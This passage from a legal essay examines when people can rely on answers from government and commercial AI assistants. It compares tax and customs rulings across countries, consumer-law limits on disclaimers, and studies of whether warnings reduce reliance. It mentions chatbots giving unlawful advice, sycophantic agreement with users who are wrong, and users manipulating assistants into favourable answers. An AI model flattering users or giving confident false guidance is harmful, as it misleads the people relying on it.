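If the department had instead paid her for all eight weeks and then demanded the £360 back, she would be in a better position, because British law generally lets it waive such debts. In *R (K) v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions* (2023), the department had overpaid a claimant by more than £8,000, and officials had repeatedly assured her that she was entitled to the money. The High Court in London ruled that the department's refusal to waive the debt was unlawful. The woman in the example could make a similar argument.

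The result would also change if the statute let the department extend the four weeks when it saw fit. Keeping the promise would then be lawful, and the department would have to justify breaking it. It could point out that the answer was a mistake and that *Coughlan* concerned a promise to only a few people. If the assistant had told 5,000 claimants the same thing, honouring every answer could cost £1.8 million. The claimant could reply that each person had asked about their own trip and received a personal answer, and that the department could have limited the cost by checking the assistant sooner. A court might well order the department to reconsider her case rather than to pay her.

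| Legal system | If the statute fixes four weeks | If the department may allow longer |
|---|---|---|
| England | No payment for the extra weeks | The court weighs fairness against the department's reasons, and may order a new decision |
| EU law, for a benefit it governs | No payment | Protection is possible if the assurance was precise and came from an authorised source |
| Netherlands | Probably no payment, but possibly compensation for her loss | Payment, or compensation if other interests prevail |
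| Canada and Australia | No payment | At most, a fair hearing before the department decides |
| United States | No payment | Almost certainly no payment |

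## Which official answers can people rely on, from chatbots to advance rulings?

The benefits department in the last example could not honour its assistant's answer because no statute allowed it to pay for the extra weeks. Tax and customs statutes often avoid this problem by letting an authority issue an advance ruling, which is an official answer, usually in writing, on how the law applies to a person's stated facts. The ruling binds the authority even if it misstates the law. The authority has the power to honour the mistake because the legislature has required it to do so.

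The same authorities also answer many questions in ways that bind them less, or not at all. The Australian Taxation Office (ATO) is a useful example because it publishes what protection most of its answers give. A taxpayer who follows a wrong answer and pays too little can owe the unpaid tax, interest on it, and a penalty for the error in her return. The weaker kinds of answer protect her only from the interest and the penalty, so she still owes the tax, which may be the largest of the three amounts.

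### Five kinds of answer from one tax office

The table runs from the weakest protection to the strongest.

| Answer | Who can use it | What the person must supply | Protection if it is wrong | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual assistant | Anyone | A typed question | Unclear; at best, interest and penalties | The ATO can change it at any time |
| Published guidance | Anyone | Nothing, but she must judge whether it fits her case | Interest and penalties | Interest can start 21 days after the ATO tells her the correct position |
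| Oral ruling | One individual | Proof of identity and the facts, by telephone | Tax, interest and penalties | The facts or the law change, or a later ruling replaces it |
| Private ruling | The named taxpayer | All the relevant facts, on a form or in a letter | Tax, interest and penalties | On its end date or, for income tax, usually at the end of the income year |
| Public ruling | Everyone in the group it describes | Nothing | Tax, interest and penalties | On its end date, or when the ATO withdraws it for new arrangements |

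*ATO adopts Nuance virtual assistant* (Bushell-Embling, 2016) reports that the ATO's virtual assistant, Alex, launched in March 2016 and had held more than 950,000 conversations by that December. The ATO now lists Alex among its uses of AI. *How our advice and guidance protects you* (ATO, 2025) sets out the protection for about two dozen products, but Alex is not among them. The closest products it covers are website material and online calculators, which protect a person from interest and penalties but not from the tax.

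It is uncertain whether Alex's answers qualify even for that. The Federal Register of Legislation's *Taxation Administration Act 1953* (2024), as in force in October 2024, exempts a person from interest if she reasonably relied in good faith on advice from the Commissioner, who heads the ATO, or on a publication that the Commissioner had approved in writing. Nobody approves a newly generated answer in writing. To call it the Commissioner's advice, a court would have to treat a computer's output as the Commissioner's own, and Joseph Pintarich lost his case over that difficulty. The protection also doesn't apply if the ATO has labelled the advice non-binding, so the ATO could remove it by adding one line under the chat window.

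The question will matter more as AI-generated answers spread. The ATO has begun a trial of AI-based search, according to iTnews' *ATO to trial AI smart search in two phases*. It has also warned taxpayers against relying on AI for tax advice, as Information Age's *Don't trust AI or finfluencers this tax time, ATO says* reports.

Ordinary guidance has a clearer status. The ATO says it will generally stand by its guidance unless it has a good reason not to, but it leaves readers to decide whether general information fits their own circumstances. If they decide wrongly, they usually owe the tax but no interest or penalty. Some products offer no protection, such as discussion papers and the edited copies of other people's private rulings that the ATO puts online.

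Under Australian laws that do not allow legally binding rulings, the ATO may give advice that it calls "administratively binding". It considers itself bound by this advice, and a person who relies on it does not have to pay the tax shortfall. Exceptions weaken this protection. One applies when the ATO reconsiders and decides that its advice was legally wrong, which is when a taxpayer most needs protection. That exception is hard to reconcile with the ATO's promise to forgive the shortfall, and a taxpayer with a formal ruling does not face this uncertainty.

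An oral ruling is the formal ruling that most resembles a conversation with an assistant. The ATO's *Oral rulings* (2025) explains that an individual can ask for one by telephone after proving her identity. The ATO will not give one on business matters, most indirect taxes, or anything complex, such as a question that requires examining documents or a long chain of reasoning. The caller receives a registration identifier but no written copy, though the ruling still protects her from the tax itself, as a written one would.

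Nobody has to apply for a public ruling. The Commissioner publishes it, and it binds the ATO towards everyone it covers. Under the Act, a person relies on a ruling simply by acting in accordance with it. Unlike a claimant in negligence, she does not have to prove that she read it or that it changed her mind, so neither side has to argue about what she was thinking when she filled in her return.

All three kinds of ruling bind only the ATO. A taxpayer may ignore a ruling she disagrees with, though she then takes the risk that the ATO was right.

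### One private ruling, from application to tax return

A hypothetical payroll officer wants to take an accounting course that costs A$8,000. If she can deduct the fee from her taxable income and her marginal tax rate is 30%, she saves A$2,400. Australian law allows the deduction if the course maintains or improves the knowledge she needs for her present job, but not if it prepares her for a new one.

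She applies for a private ruling on a form or by letter and pays nothing, unless her case needs a valuer, whose fee the ATO may pass on. AustLII's legal handbook *Private rulings and oral rulings* described both kinds of ruling as free in 2018. She has to ask a definite question, preferably one with a yes or no answer, say which income year it concerns, and describe all the relevant facts. For study expenses, a model ruling in the ATO's *Private rulings* (2025) lists these as the course, her duties at work, her reasons for studying, her plans afterwards, and the expense. The ATO does not rule on hypothetical plans, so she must be seriously considering the course.

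If the ATO thinks it needs more information, the Act requires it to ask her for it. It usually does so within 14 days and gives her 28 days to reply. If it has to assume something, such as that her employer will not repay the fee, it must tell her first and let her respond. It may also refuse to rule, for example because it is already auditing her on the same point, but it must then give her written reasons.

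The ATO aims to finish private rulings within 28 days of receiving everything it needs. It did so for 84% of them in the year to June 2026 (ATO, *Service commitments 2025–26*, 2026) and 82% in the next four months (ATO, *Current year performance*, 2026), against a target of 80%. These figures exclude the time an applicant spends gathering facts, so her whole wait may be longer. After 60 days she can formally demand a ruling. If the ATO neither rules nor refuses within another 30 days, she can lodge an objection with a draft of the ruling she thinks it should have made.

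The ruling must identify her, the arrangement and the legal provision it covers, and state that it is a private ruling. She relies on it by taking the course as she described it and claiming the deduction in her return. The ATO puts an edited copy online without her name. A colleague who finds the copy and takes the same course gets no protection from it.

### When the facts, the law or the ruling turn out differently

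If the payroll officer's application left out that she planned to resign and open an accounting practice, the ruling would describe someone studying to do her present job better. The ATO is not bound if the real arrangement differs materially from the one described, so she would owe the A$2,400 with interest, and perhaps a penalty. The same would happen if her application was complete but her plans later changed materially.

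An ATO private ruling on a deduction stops applying if Parliament repeals the deduction, because the ruling covered only the old provision. If Parliament rewrites the provision but keeps the same idea, the ruling applies to the new wording. The ATO normally keeps private rulings short so that the law is less likely to change during the period they cover.

The ruling may also be wrong from the start. If her application was complete and the ATO wrongly told her she could deduct the fee, it has to accept the deduction, and she keeps the A$2,400 at other taxpayers' expense. The ATO can revise an income tax ruling only if neither the arrangement nor the income year has begun. Under the Act, an arrangement has begun once someone has signed a contract that requires it, so if her enrolment commits her to the course, the ATO can no longer revise the ruling.

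If the mistake goes against her, she can object to the ruling as she would to a tax assessment, or object to the assessment itself once the ATO has issued one for that year. She can also claim the deduction anyway. Departing from a ruling carries no penalty in itself, but if her own view proves wrong, she owes the tax and interest, and may owe a penalty if she took too little care. The Commissioner may correct the mistake without being asked, but has no duty to consider doing so. A taxpayer who relies on an overly strict ruling may therefore pay too much tax without ever finding out.

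An applicant might also try to collect several private rulings and use the best one, but the Act discourages this. If a second ruling conflicts with the first, it replaces the first only if she told the ATO about the first when she applied for the second. Otherwise, the second ruling has no effect.

### Rulings in the United States, the European Union and France

Other systems also bind authorities to some of their answers, but at very different prices.

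| System | Fee | Usual wait | Who is bound | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian private ruling | None | 28 days from full information in about four cases out of five | The ATO | Usually one income year |
| US private letter ruling | $43,700, with some reductions | Often six months or more | The tax agency, towards the applicant | No fixed term; the agency can revoke it |
| EU Binding Tariff Information | None, except costs such as laboratory tests | Up to 120 days after customs accepts the application, sometimes longer | Customs authorities and the holder | Three years |
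| French published interpretation | None | None | The tax administration | Until the administration changes it |

The American equivalent of a private ruling is the private letter ruling from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). The agency's lawyers answer a taxpayer's written question about her tax status or the tax effects of a transaction before she files the relevant return, according to the IRS definition quoted in Current Federal Tax Developments' *Annual Procedural Updates* (2025). The standard fee in 2026 is $43,700, and certain small organisations pay reduced fees of $3,450 or $9,775, according to the accounting firm RSM. Under the IRS's *Rev. Proc. 2026-1* (2026), a multinational company pays $121,600 for a first advance agreement with the IRS on how its subsidiaries price their dealings with one another.

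A US statute bars anyone from using or citing a letter ruling as precedent, so a second taxpayer with the same facts has to pay for her own. The IRS can revoke a ruling, but it normally does so only for the future if the applicant disclosed the controlling facts, carried out the transaction as described and relied on the ruling in good faith, and if the law has not changed. Groom Law Group warns that the IRS does not refund the fee for a ruling on an employee benefit plan if the applicant omitted a material fact.

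In the European Union, importers and exporters can apply for Binding Tariff Information, a decision on which customs code applies to their goods. The code largely determines the duty. An importer describes one type of product to a national customs authority, often with a sample, and the decision binds customs in every member state for three years. Since May 2016 it has also bound the importer, who has to declare it when she brings in the goods, so she cannot quietly use another code if she dislikes the decision. An Australian taxpayer may disregard her ruling, but a rule that binds both sides is more useful at the border because customs officers can examine few of the huge number of consignments they see.

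If an importer gave inaccurate or incomplete information, the decision is void from the start. If the decision later conflicts with a new court judgment or an amended tariff, it stops applying only for the future, and the importer can sometimes keep using it for up to six months for contracts she had already signed. This grace period protects people who have acted on a decision, without leaving a mistaken one in force permanently.

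In France, taxpayers can rely on the tax administration's published interpretations of the law without applying for a ruling. Under article L80 A of the code of tax procedure, the administration cannot demand more tax from someone who followed an interpretation it had not withdrawn at the time, even if the interpretation was wrong. A companion article protects a taxpayer who received a formal position on her own facts, which the administration should normally give within three months of a complete request. In 2018 France extended the idea beyond tax, and people can now rely on official interpretations published on designated websites, as long as this does not affect third parties or override rules that directly protect health, safety or the environment.

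The French rule is the most generous of these to ordinary people, since it covers guidance they can read for free. But it binds the administration to a fixed text, and a chatbot generates new text for each user. If a French tax chatbot quoted a published interpretation accurately, the user could rely on it. If the chatbot paraphrased the interpretation incorrectly, article L80 A would probably not help the user, because the administration had never published the paraphrase.

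### Official tools that promise little or nothing

American taxpayers who cannot pay for a letter ruling can use the IRS's Interactive Tax Assistant, which gives a conclusion after the user answers a series of set questions. In *Automated Legal Guidance* (2020), the law professors Joshua Blank and Leigh Osofsky compared the tool's questions and answers with the underlying tax law. They found that it often presented complex law as if it were simple, which they call "simplexity".

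The American deduction for medical expenses shows how such a gap can arise. The law generally excludes cosmetic surgery, but allows the deduction if the surgery corrects a deformity from an accident, a disfiguring disease or a condition present at birth. If a tool told every user that cosmetic surgery is not deductible, its answer would be short and clear, but wrong for a patient who needs her face rebuilt after a car crash.

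Blank and Osofsky point out that such errors can make an answer too strict or too generous. Overly strict answers lead people to pay tax they do not owe, with little reason to suspect a mistake, while overly generous ones expose them to a later demand for payment. They argue that an automated tool does more harm in this way than a printed booklet, because its answer seems personal, comes at once and carries no qualifications. People reading a booklet at least know that it was not written for them individually.

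A taxpayer who relies on a wrong answer from the IRS's Interactive Tax Assistant has little legal protection. A US statute requires the IRS to cancel a penalty caused by its erroneous written advice, but only if the taxpayer asked a specific question in writing and supplied adequate and accurate information. The Assistant carries a notice that its answers are not advice of that kind. The taxpayer can still argue that she had reasonable cause for her mistake, which may remove the penalty, but she still owes the tax.

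In 2022 Blank and Osofsky reported on automated guidance to the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, after interviewing officials who worked with such tools. The Conference then recommended that agencies explain the tools' limits in plain language, keep the tools up to date, and help users reach a person. It also asked agencies to consider whether good-faith reliance on a tool should be a defence against penalties, and to tell users prominently what they decided. Such a defence would give the assistant's answers roughly the same standing as the ATO's website guidance. In their book *Automated Agencies* (2025), Blank and Osofsky accept that automated guidance saves effort for both the public and the government. But they object that agencies make it look more personal than it is, overlook how far people rely on it, and fail to disclose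 that the law does not let people rely on it.

*Are IRS Chatbots Really Helping Taxpayers?* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the inspector general responsible for the IRS found the agency's chatbot performance data unreliable, which limits the agency's ability to tell whether the chatbots are effective. An agency without reliable data could not estimate what it would cost to honour its chatbots' answers.

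New York City's MyCity chatbot gave worse answers than an oversimplified tool would. The city launched it in October 2023, using Microsoft's AI services, to help business owners with local rules. In March 2024 The Markup, an investigative technology news organisation, reported that it was telling businesses to break the law. The chatbot said that employers could take a share of their workers' tips and that shops could refuse cash, both illegal in the city. Landlords there must also accept tenants who pay with government housing vouchers, but when ten of The Markup's staff asked about this, the chatbot told all ten that landlords did not have to.

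The city kept the chatbot online and strengthened its warnings. In January 2026 a new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called it "functionally unusable" and announced that he would close it to save money. A landlord who had turned away a voucher holder on the chatbot's advice would have had no good way to hold the city to that advice. He should not have been able to hold the city to it fully, because allowing him to discriminate would have harmed the tenant. The French exclusion for third parties deals with this case well. He could still be spared a fine without the tenant losing her claim.

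The British government has been more cautious with GOV.UK Chat, which answers questions using pages from its main website. After a first pilot, the Government Digital Service, which runs the site, reported in January 2024 that nearly 70% of users found the answers useful and just under 65% were satisfied. It also concluded that the answers were not as accurate as people need GOV.UK to be, and that a few were invented. A larger trial for businesses followed in late 2024, and in 2025 the government planned to add a chatbot to its GOV.UK app. The models have improved greatly since the first pilot, so its results are weak evidence of accuracy today.

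The pilot's finding about trust is likely to last longer. The service warned users that answers could be wrong, but some dismissed the risk because they trusted the GOV.UK name. A government that puts a chatbot under its most trusted brand gives people a reason to rely on it, and none of the pilot's warnings offered them a remedy if they relied on a wrong answer.

### What makes a binding answer affordable

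Authorities that issue rulings limit their exposure in six main ways, and an assistant could manage most of them during a conversation.

| Feature | How it limits the cost | Could an assistant supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Full disclosure | The authority does not pay for facts it never heard | Partly, by asking set questions on narrow topics |
| A named applicant | Strangers cannot claim on the same error | Yes, if the user logs in |
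| A fixed question | The authority knows what it has promised | Yes, by restating the question for the user to confirm |
| A record | Neither side can dispute what the answer was | Yes, with a saved copy and a reference number |
| An expiry date | An old error cannot run for years | Yes, by printing the date on the answer |
| Prospective withdrawal | The authority can stop further losses and still honour past reliance | Only if the law provides for it |

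Limiting a ruling to its named applicant saves the most money. Suppose the ATO's mistake about the accounting course appeared in a public chatbot answer, and 20,000 people copied it and each claimed A$2,400. The ATO would lose A$48 million. The same mistake in a private ruling costs it A$2,400, because the ruling protects only the payroll officer. Now suppose an assistant held 950,000 conversations, and 1% of them led to an error worth A$200 in tax (the 1% and the A$200 are invented). Honouring every error would cost A$1.9 million. An authority therefore probably has more to fear from one exploitable answer than from many scattered errors.

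A public ruling is an exception, since it has no named applicant and can cost the authority a lot. The ATO accepts this risk because it drafts the text carefully, publishes it once and can withdraw it for new cases. A language model's answers have none of these safeguards unless someone reviews them first.

A fixed question also keeps the work manageable. Bloomberg Law's *IRS Will Restart ‘Significant-Issue’ Letter Rulings on Spin-Offs* (2026) reports that the IRS said in May 2026 it would resume ruling on single "significant issues" within certain company reorganisations, so that a company need not ask about the whole transaction. An assistant could do something similar on a small scale if, before giving a binding answer, it wrote out the question and the facts, asked the user to correct them, and saved the confirmed version.

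The record also needs to show earlier answers, because someone who wants a favourable answer can keep asking until a model makes a mistake. If each attempt had an independent 2% chance of producing the error they want, the chance of getting it at least once in 50 attempts would be 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. Australia's rule on conflicting rulings would stop them from relying on it, because a later answer counts only if they disclosed the earlier one. An assistant that could identify the person could also look up the earlier answer itself.

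Full disclosure is the hardest feature to supply in a chat, because a person who does not know the rule cannot know which facts it depends on. The payroll officer might never think to mention her plan to resign unless somebody asked. The ATO therefore requires its staff to ask for whatever information they need, and it refuses oral rulings on matters too complex to settle over the telephone. An assistant could do the same, with a checklist of facts for each topic and a short list of topics on which it may give a binding answer. For the benefit claimant who wanted to travel, the checklist might contain only her dates, her reason for going and her benefit, which the department already knew.

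Withdrawing an official answer prospectively, so that people who have already acted on it stay protected, requires legislation. An assistant can tell a logged-in user that the authority has changed its answer, but only a statute can settle whether she may finish a trip or course she began under the old one. Proposals for certified chatbot answers also depend on legislation when a public body runs the chatbot.

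These features limit the harm from each error, but not how often errors happen. A trained official normally spends days or weeks on a private ruling, while an assistant replies in seconds. A reply that quick is tolerable for a question such as how many weeks a claimant may spend abroad, where an authority can test the assistant against every likely version of the question, but it would be reckless for a question about reorganising a company.

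### Certainty for those who can pay

The standard objection to advance rulings is that well-advised people buy certainty while everyone else makes do with a chatbot. *The Inequity of Informal Guidance* (Blank and Osofsky, 2022) makes a version of this objection, arguing that wealthier taxpayers benefit from formal law and professional advice while others depend on simplified guidance that does not protect them in the same way. American fees support the objection, since even the lowest reduced fee, $3,450, is more than many households could save from a favourable ruling.

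Businesses also complain about the price. *AICPA Urges IRS To Create Lower Private Ruling Fee Class* (Glover, 2025) reports that in December 2025 the American Institute of CPAs, the main body for US accountants, asked for a cheaper category of letter ruling. According to CPA Practice Advisor, the request concerned simple cases in which small companies had missed a deadline or made a mistake over their tax status. These companies are often asking the IRS to excuse a paperwork error, which hardly justifies a $43,700 fee.

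The objection is weaker against Australia, which charges no fee for a private ruling and offers oral rulings only to individuals. But a free ruling still favours people who know it exists and can write a good application. An adviser writing in CityNews, a Canberra newspaper, thought most people could not easily apply for a private ruling without professional help. Large companies have no such difficulty. According to the ATO's *Ratings tables* (2026), public and multinational businesses made 528 requests for rulings and other tailored advice in 2025–26, about 10% more than the year before, and the ATO completed 496.

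Abolishing rulings would make large transactions riskier without helping the people who cannot get rulings, and it would leave the chatbot as unreliable as before. Extending the oral ruling would help them more, since it already gives an individual with a simple question full protection through a telephone call. An assistant that identified the caller, asked the same questions and issued a reference number could offer that protection at any hour and in many languages. The ATO would still have to decide, topic by topic, whether the assistant was accurate enough for its answers to be binding.

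## Can a warning that the assistant may be wrong prevent liability?

Many deployers put a warning such as "AI can make mistakes" under the chat window. Their best legal support for relying on it is an English case about a bank reference, *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1963). Hedley Byrne, an advertising agency, had placed orders for a client, Easipower, on terms that made the agency liable for the cost. It wanted to know whether Easipower could pay, and *Absence of Negligence in Hedley Byrne v Heller* recounts that the agency's bank enquired by telephone. Easipower's bank, Heller & Partners, gave a favourable reference free of charge. Its letter was headed "without responsibility on the part of this bank", according to an encyclopedia entry, *Hedley Byrne Heller*. The agency relied on the reference and lost £17,000.

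In Hedley Byrne v Heller, the House of Lords established that a person who gives careless advice can be liable for financial loss even without a contract, if they have assumed responsibility for the advice. Claims like Moffatt's derive from that ruling. Heller was not liable because it had refused responsibility in the same letter that gave the advice, so the judges did not have to decide whether it had been careless.

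That result is fair between two businesses. The agency asked a favour of a bank that was not its own, and the bank's answer came with a refusal of responsibility. The agency could have paid for a credit report, asked Easipower for money in advance or declined the orders. A customer who asks a shop about its returns policy is in a different position, because the shop is the only source and is trying to sell her something.

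### How consumer law limits disclaimers

British legislation now restricts disclaimers like Heller's. Section 3 of the Misrepresentation Act 1967 covers contract terms that exclude liability for a false statement made before the contract. Such a term works only if it is reasonable, and the business relying on it must prove that it is. The section has not applied to consumer contracts since 2015, but it would still apply if a restaurant bought an oven after a supplier's assistant misstated its size. The Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 extended a similar test to notices outside contracts.

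*Smith v Eric S Bush* (1990) shows how much this changed. A surveyor inspecting a modest house for a mortgage lender failed to notice that the chimneys had lost their support. The buyer relied on his report, although it disclaimed responsibility and advised her to get her own, and a chimney later collapsed. The surveyor argued, as Heller had, that the disclaimer prevented any duty of care from arising. The House of Lords rejected this argument because it would let a well-worded disclaimer escape the Act altogether. It held that the disclaimer had to be reasonable and that this one was not, considering the parties' bargaining power, the cost of getting advice elsewhere, the difficulty of the task and which side could more easily bear or insure the loss.

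A shop would probably do badly on most of these points too. Its customer cannot negotiate the warning under a chat window, stating its own returns policy is not difficult, and it can spread the cost of errors over all its sales. Its strongest argument is that a telephone call to check costs far less than a survey.

For consumers, the Consumer Rights Act 2015 replaced the reasonableness test with a fairness test. A term or notice does not bind a consumer if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance in the parties' rights to her disadvantage. Thomas Bingham, the judge in *MFK*, later explained good faith as fair and open dealing, without hidden traps. The Act's list of terms that may be unfair includes terms that limit a trader's duty to respect commitments made by its agents. An assistant is not strictly an agent, but a term that lets a shop disown commitments made by an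 assistant it uses in place of an agent has the same effect.

The Act is stricter about services. If section 50 makes an assistant's answer part of the contract, no term can exclude the trader's liability for it. But the trader's own qualifications of the answer also count, so a court has to decide whether a warning is a qualification or an exclusion. "You can claim after travelling if our staff approve" is a qualified promise. "AI can make mistakes" does not change the promise and only shifts the risk of its being false to the customer, so a court should treat it as an attempted exclusion.

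In Germany, section 305b of the Civil Code gives individual agreements priority over standard business terms. If a furniture shop's assistant agrees to deliver a sofa by Friday, a standard term under which only staff can confirm delivery dates generally cannot undo that agreement, but the customer must first show that there was one. It would not help the shop much to argue that an answer its assistant gives to thousands of people is itself a standard term, because section 305c resolves doubts about the meaning of standard terms against the business that uses them.

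### Four ways to warn a customer

| Warning | Example | Likely effect on a consumer's claim |
|---|---|---|
| General notice | "AI can make mistakes" | Small, though it may help to show that the deployer took care |
| Specific notice beside the answer | "Refund rules must be confirmed by staff" | Large, if staff are easy to reach |
| Link to the correct page | The returns policy | Small, if the answer contradicts the page |
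| Term in the conditions of use | "The assistant's answers do not bind us" | Very small |

The effect of a general warning depends on the legal claim. In the Hangzhou case, warnings helped show that the provider had taken reasonable care. Security Management's *Court Holds Google Liable for Incorrect AI Answers* (2026) reports that in the Munich case, a notice advising users to verify the information did not protect Google. The Munich ruling seems right, because a warning to readers cannot take away the rights of the publishers Google had wrongly accused.

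*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of research on how people use such assistants, cites *Moffatt* as a sign that disclaimers offer organisations limited protection. The case supports this only weakly, because the tribunal did not discuss a disclaimer on Air Canada's chatbot. A public authority may gain more from a general notice, because *MFK* protects only statements without a relevant qualification. But a notice under every answer gives nobody a reason to doubt a particular one, so a court could fairly hold that it is not a relevant qualification.

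A specific notice is more useful because the customer learns what to check and with whom. If "Refund rules must be confirmed by staff" had appeared beside the 90-day answer, the shoe customer would have had little excuse for taking a train before calling the shop. None of the chatbot rulings tested such a notice. Under the factors in *Smith v Eric S Bush*, it should protect a shop whose staff answer the phone promptly, but not one that leaves customers waiting for hours. It would also become ineffective if the shop attached it to every subject, because customers would stop noticing it.

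A link to the correct page did not protect Air Canada from liability, and a related argument by the clinic in Hamm also failed. The clinic argued that patients would also look at each doctor's profile on its website, which was accurate, according to the judgment published by Verbraucherzentrale NRW, the consumer association in the case. In an English case, *Redgrave v Hurd* (1881), a solicitor agreed to buy another solicitor's house and join his practice after the seller overstated the practice's income. The buyer could have discovered the truth from papers the seller showed him, but the Court of Appeal still let him cancel the contract. Negligence is harder to prove because the claimant must show that it was reasonable to rely on the answer.

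A correction counts for more if the customer has signed it. In *Peekay v ANZ* (2006), a bank employee misdescribed an investment. The investor then signed, without reading, documents that described it correctly, and so could not rely on the earlier description. A customer who ticks a box beside the correct refund rule at the checkout is in a similar position, though a court would probably be more lenient with her than with an investor.

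Few customers read the conditions of use, and the assistant's answer comes later and is more specific. Singapore Law Watch's *Chatbot glitches* argues that standard terms of service are no longer enough. It recommends prominent warnings about AI, and suggests that whether a disclaimer is reasonable depends on what the business does as well as what it writes. Hinojosa objects to boilerplate disclaimers generally, because they undermine the trust a business invites when it presents a chatbot as its official customer service. Between companies that negotiate their contracts, a term in the conditions can still prevent liability, as Heller's heading did, if it meets the test in section 3.

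### Does everyone know that AI makes mistakes?

The Hamm court found no basis for assuming that consumers check a chatbot's answers. Even if every customer knew that the answer could be wrong, it would often be sensible to act on it. Both points count against a deployer who might argue that anyone who believes a chatbot without checking is at fault because everyone knows AI makes mistakes.

Schneier on Security's *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (2026) cites tests in which about 10% of Google's AI Overviews contained mistakes. Suppose the shoe customer knew that her shop's assistant had the same error rate. If the 90-day answer is right, she gains £78 from the trip (the £120 refund less the £30 shoes and the £12 fare). If it is wrong, she loses £17. The trip is therefore worth £68.50 on average, and would be worth making even if the answer had only a one-in-five chance of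 being right.

Checking first would have saved the customer only £1.70 on average, because there was a one-in-ten chance of a wrong answer that would cost her £17. That is less than ten minutes' pay at the British minimum wage. If a wrong answer would have cost her £2,000, checking would have been worth £200, and not checking would have been careless. General knowledge that AI makes mistakes is therefore a good reason to expect customers to check when a lot of money is at stake and the check is easy, but not to reject every claim.

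Knowing that some answers are wrong also does not help people recognise which ones. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments on this with 301 people and three language models. Participants saw a model's answer and explanation, then estimated how likely the answer was to be right. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's confidence, calculated from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers. Given one right and one wrong answer, the model's confidence was higher for the right one 75% to 78% of the time, while people's confidence was higher for it only about 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Longer explanations made people more confident without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but that does not make the remaining ones easier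 to spot.

### Do warnings make people more careful?

The Stack's *In “remarkable” court submission, Air Canada argued its chatbot is responsible* quotes the view that a clear and conspicuous disclaimer "goes a long way to educating consumers", although it cannot remove a company's duties under consumer law. Most experimental evidence is less encouraging about whether disclaimers educate consumers.

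Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, gave 186 medical students three ambiguous cases to diagnose, then showed each student advice, attributed to ChatGPT, that contradicted the student's diagnosis. Students who saw a prominent warning changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time, compared with 15.3% for those who did not see one. The odds ratio was 1.09, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.46 to 2.59, so the experiment could have missed a large effect in either direction. Students also gave the advice little weight even without the warning, so there was little reliance for a warning to reduce.

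A larger experiment found that warnings can change what people think of a chatbot without reliably changing its influence on them. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with a chatbot instructed to take their side. A banner identifying the chatbot as AI had no detectable effect. Banners warning that it might agree with people even when they were wrong reduced trust by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, but did not reliably change how far people thought they were in the right or how willing they were to make amends. The results do not rule out a small effect on how people judged their own conduct. Advice about a personal conflict also differs from a statement about a refund rule, because a customer can look up the rule.

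The best evidence for disclaimers comes from Bo, Wan and Anderson's *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), an experiment with 400 recruits. Participants answered logic questions from a law school admission test, saw advice from a language model and could then change their answers. Half the advice was wrong. When a reminder to verify the information followed each piece of advice, people still followed 44% of the bad advice that differed from their own answer, compared with 56% without the reminder. They also accepted good advice slightly more often, though that difference could be chance. When people had to estimate the number of objects in a picture, the reminder did not significantly improve the balance between accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice. Bo and colleagues suspect that people learn to ignore a reminder they see every time.

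People become more careful when they find out that an assistant has been wrong. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had participants discuss five difficult questions with an assistant. For some participants, the assistant argued for the wrong answer in each of the first four conversations. In the fifth, it persuaded them 21% of the time if the researchers had revealed the correct answer after each conversation, and 48% of the time if they had not. A shop's customers are usually in the same position as the participants who were not told, because they learn that an answer was wrong only after they have acted on it.

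Warnings also seem to work better when they apply to specific answers. Steyvers and colleagues found that people were better at judging whether answers were correct when the wording matched the model's confidence, from "I am not sure" to "I am sure". This did not help them answer the questions correctly, so a customer who sees that an answer is doubtful still needs somewhere to check it. Blanchard and colleagues similarly conclude from other studies that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects, while citing sources and describing where an AI system tends to fail looked more promising. Few of these studies observed real customers using a company's own assistant.

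A court may still expect people to take more care than they do in experiments, since the legal standard is often how a reasonable person would behave. The experimental evidence is more damaging to a deployer that claims it took reasonable care by displaying a notice. If research shows that the notice hardly changes what customers do, the deployer needs other evidence of reasonable care, such as tests of the assistant's answers.

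### Leading questions and deliberate tricks

The Hamm court did not decide what should happen if a user provokes a false answer with a leading question. Section 242 of the German Civil Code requires people to perform their obligations in good faith, and courts have derived from it the principle that people may not rely on a legal position they obtained dishonestly. Under this principle, the result should depend on whether the user was honest. A patient who types "Rick and Nick are both specialists, aren't they?" is only asking for confirmation of what she believes. AI systems are known to agree with users who are wrong, as Ibrahim and colleagues describe, so a deployer should expect such questions and test for them. The patient should therefore keep any claim she has.

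Consumer associations need a slightly different rule, because they ask questions in order to find violations. German courts generally allow test purchases if the buyer behaves like an ordinary customer, but treat it as an abuse if the buyer uses underhand methods to bring about the violation. An association could therefore ask the patient's leading question and sue over the answer. But it should lose if it instructed the chatbot to call the doctors specialists, because no ordinary patient would do that.

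A user who deliberately manipulates an assistant should have no claim, as with the one-dollar car. German law has a comparable rule for conditional rights. Under section 162 of the Civil Code, if a person brings about the event her right depends on in bad faith, the law treats the event as not having happened. English law has no general duty of good faith in contracts, but would usually reach the same result because the manipulator did not believe the answer.

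Someone who already knows the right answer has not been misled either, even if she asked in good faith. A customer who has reason to suspect a mistake is harder to judge. Suppose the shoe customer had seen "30 days" on her receipt and asked whether members of the shop's loyalty scheme had longer. If the assistant said they had 90 days, she could reasonably take this as an exception. If she had only asked for the time limit and been given a figure that contradicted her receipt, she should have called the shop before taking the train. In a negligence claim, an English court can reduce the compensation to reflect her share of the blame. If it held her half responsible, she would receive £8.50 instead of £17.

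### Would free help disappear without disclaimers?

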